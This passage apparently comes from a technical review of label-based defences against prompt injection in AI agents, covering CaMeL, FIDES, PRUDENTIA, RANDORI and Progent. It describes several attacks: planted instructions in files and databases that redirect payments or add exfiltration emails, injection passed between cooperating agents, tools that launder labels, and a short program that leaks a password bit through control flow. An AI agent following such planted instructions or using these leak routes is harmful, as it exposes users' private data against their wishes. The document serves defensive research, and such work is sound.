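*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a much worse result from rerunning CaMeL on the banking tasks with the newer GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and only 18 with them on. Banking is a hard case for these systems. Costa and colleagues classify 44 percent of the banking tasks as requiring the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads, as when a user asks it to pay a bill described in a file.

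Garby and colleagues' own agent, RANDORI, completed 36 of the 48 runs with its rules on. It first practises on an artificial bank account, where it can correct its program without touching real data. The program can also endorse particular data, meaning it treats untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. There were only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are about 20 percentage points or more, but CaMeL's fall is large enough to take seriously.

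Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of RANDORI's 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Labels can't prevent this, because the user did ask the agent to act on the file's contents.

Garby and colleagues also found that about two-thirds of the banking attacks need a tool that the user's task would never involve. An agent that plans before reading anything defeats those attacks without any labels, so a high security score may be weak evidence that the labels work. In one exception, CaMeL was asked to follow a file's instructions precisely and wrote a program that could carry out whatever command the file contained. With the policies off, an attacker could use that program to bypass the separation between the two models.

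### Fewer approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, argue that these comparisons are unfair to label systems. An undefended agent completes more tasks, but in practice people approve its riskier actions one by one. Kolluri's team therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without any approval if it had to ask before every serious action that the rules didn't clear.

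| Agent, running on o3-mini | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, asking before every serious action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label rules | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA extends FIDES. It gives the planning model the rules, so the model can avoid plans that would break them. It can also ask the user to endorse data once. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email and let the agent do all ten, whereas FIDES might ask ten times.

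This is a fairer comparison for an agent that people supervise during the day, but the experiment assumes that they reject every harmful request. Endorsement also makes mistakes more dangerous, because someone who endorses an email without spotting its hidden instruction gives that instruction the user's full authority. Nobody is available to approve requests at night, so only the score without approvals is relevant to the triage agent.

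### Attackers who know the defence

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and their designers didn't have these defences in mind. Narisetty and colleagues point out that earlier defences also scored well on fixed attacks. When researchers then designed attacks specifically against twelve of those earlier defences, most of the defences failed more than 90 percent of the time.

Narisetty and colleagues ran a similar test on Progent, which restricts tool calls with written rules instead of labels. Progent reduced the attack success rate on a small Qwen model from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. An attack designed with Progent in mind succeeded no more often, at 2.6 percent. These results are encouraging but limited evidence, because the test used one handwritten attack template and a weak model.

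Other researchers have found gaps at the edges of the tracked system. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three CaMeL agents. One read a database, one sent notifications by email and Slack, and a third coordinated them. The user asked the agents to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to also email the data to an outside address.

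The planted text never reached the first two planning models. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary into a sentence addressed to the notification agent, which treated the whole sentence as its user's request. The notification agent's planner followed the planted instruction and added the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues had turned off CaMeL's data policies, so the demonstration shows that a stranger can change the plan, but some policies might still have blocked the email.

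Their fix sends instructions and data to the next agent separately and keeps the labels attached. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time with no defence, 0.2 percent with separate CaMeL agents and never with the fix. The fix also lowered task completion. A notifier that fills in a template avoids the problem because it contains no model that could follow instructions in the text.

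An untrustworthy tool can also remove a label. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes a tool that received a private email in one call and returned it in the next. CaMeL labelled the second reply public and let the agent send it to an untrusted recipient, although it had blocked the agent from sending the same email directly. The operator had declared that the tool had no side effects. Without that declaration, CaMeL's default policy would have blocked the first call. CaMeL and FIDES both depend on trustworthy tools, so a team has to vet each tool before relying on the labels.

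Agents that operate a graphical interface are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to such agents. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the agent clicked on the wrong thing while following its original plan. CaMeL added 1.88 times the undefended agent's token use, and FIDES, which sends its planner the full history at every step, added 29.6 times.

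### Leaks without copying

A program can reveal private data without copying any of it if the data determines which branch the program takes. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL missed some leaks of this kind. The following program leaks data in this way.

```
flag = True
hint = True
if password_starts_with_a:
    hint = False
if hint:
    flag = False
if flag:
    post_public_comment("Thanks!")
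```

If the password starts with "a", the program changes `hint`, and CaMeL labels `hint` private. The next branch doesn't run, so `flag` stays true and keeps its public label, and CaMeL allows the comment. If the password starts with another letter, `flag` becomes false and no comment appears. Anyone watching the ticket learns whether the password starts with "a", although the comment contains nothing private.

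A stranger can't normally supply this program, because CaMeL's planning model never reads the ticket. But the tracking is supposed to work for any program the model writes. CaMeL has another gap because it runs its interpreter inside an ordinary retry loop that doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a language designed for security. Garby and colleagues built such a language, which RANDORI runs on, and gave a computer-checked proof that private data can affect public results only by changing whether the program finishes.

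FIDES guarantees only that private data doesn't flow directly into a public call. An observer may still learn something about that data from which tools the agent uses and in what order, and FIDES doesn't try to prevent this. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because the agent could then make hardly any visible calls after reading anything private.

Allowing short answers through has a similar drawback, because each yes-or-no answer about private data can reveal one bit of information. FIDES includes this option, but Costa and colleagues didn't use it in their tests.

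### Who writes the labels

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. In the worked example, a triage agent reads a hostile public issue, opens a file of secrets and tries to post them in a comment. FIDES lets the agent open the file but labels the contents private, so it blocks the comment. GitHub's MCP server can now attach labels to its results, and GitHub's command-line agent has experimental support for checking them.

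Developers still have to assign the labels. In the Agent Framework, FIDES treats data from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label a source of private data leaves that data unprotected. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter.

GitHub's server labels everything in a private repository as trusted, which is simple but can be wrong. If Ben copies a stranger's bug report into the private repository, the planted text becomes trusted. The same happens if he pastes the report into his own request to the agent, as in Anthropic's exercise with the employee's cloud credentials.

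Someone also has to write the rules these systems enforce. To connect an existing MCP server to Microsoft's labelling gateway, a developer has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels through the tool, and write or choose a policy. CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so it is hard to write one that covers a whole run, such as a requirement that the agent close every incident ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks such requirements before the program starts and has the model repair any plan that breaks one.

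Labels that spread too widely remain a practical problem. In the Agent Framework, one untrusted issue makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes that issue from the prompt. To give an answer a less restrictive label, some researchers use another model to estimate which inputs influenced it, but that model can be wrong. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls for clearer principles on when software may safely relax a label.

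The triage team has only a few sources and one destination, so it can apply the permitted-flow rule without a tracking system. It can treat everything the agent writes after opening the repository as private. The notifier can then post the agent's text, with links removed, only to a channel whose members can all read the repository. Tracking would be more useful if the same agent also answered public tickets, because the software would then have to determine which replies were safe to publish.
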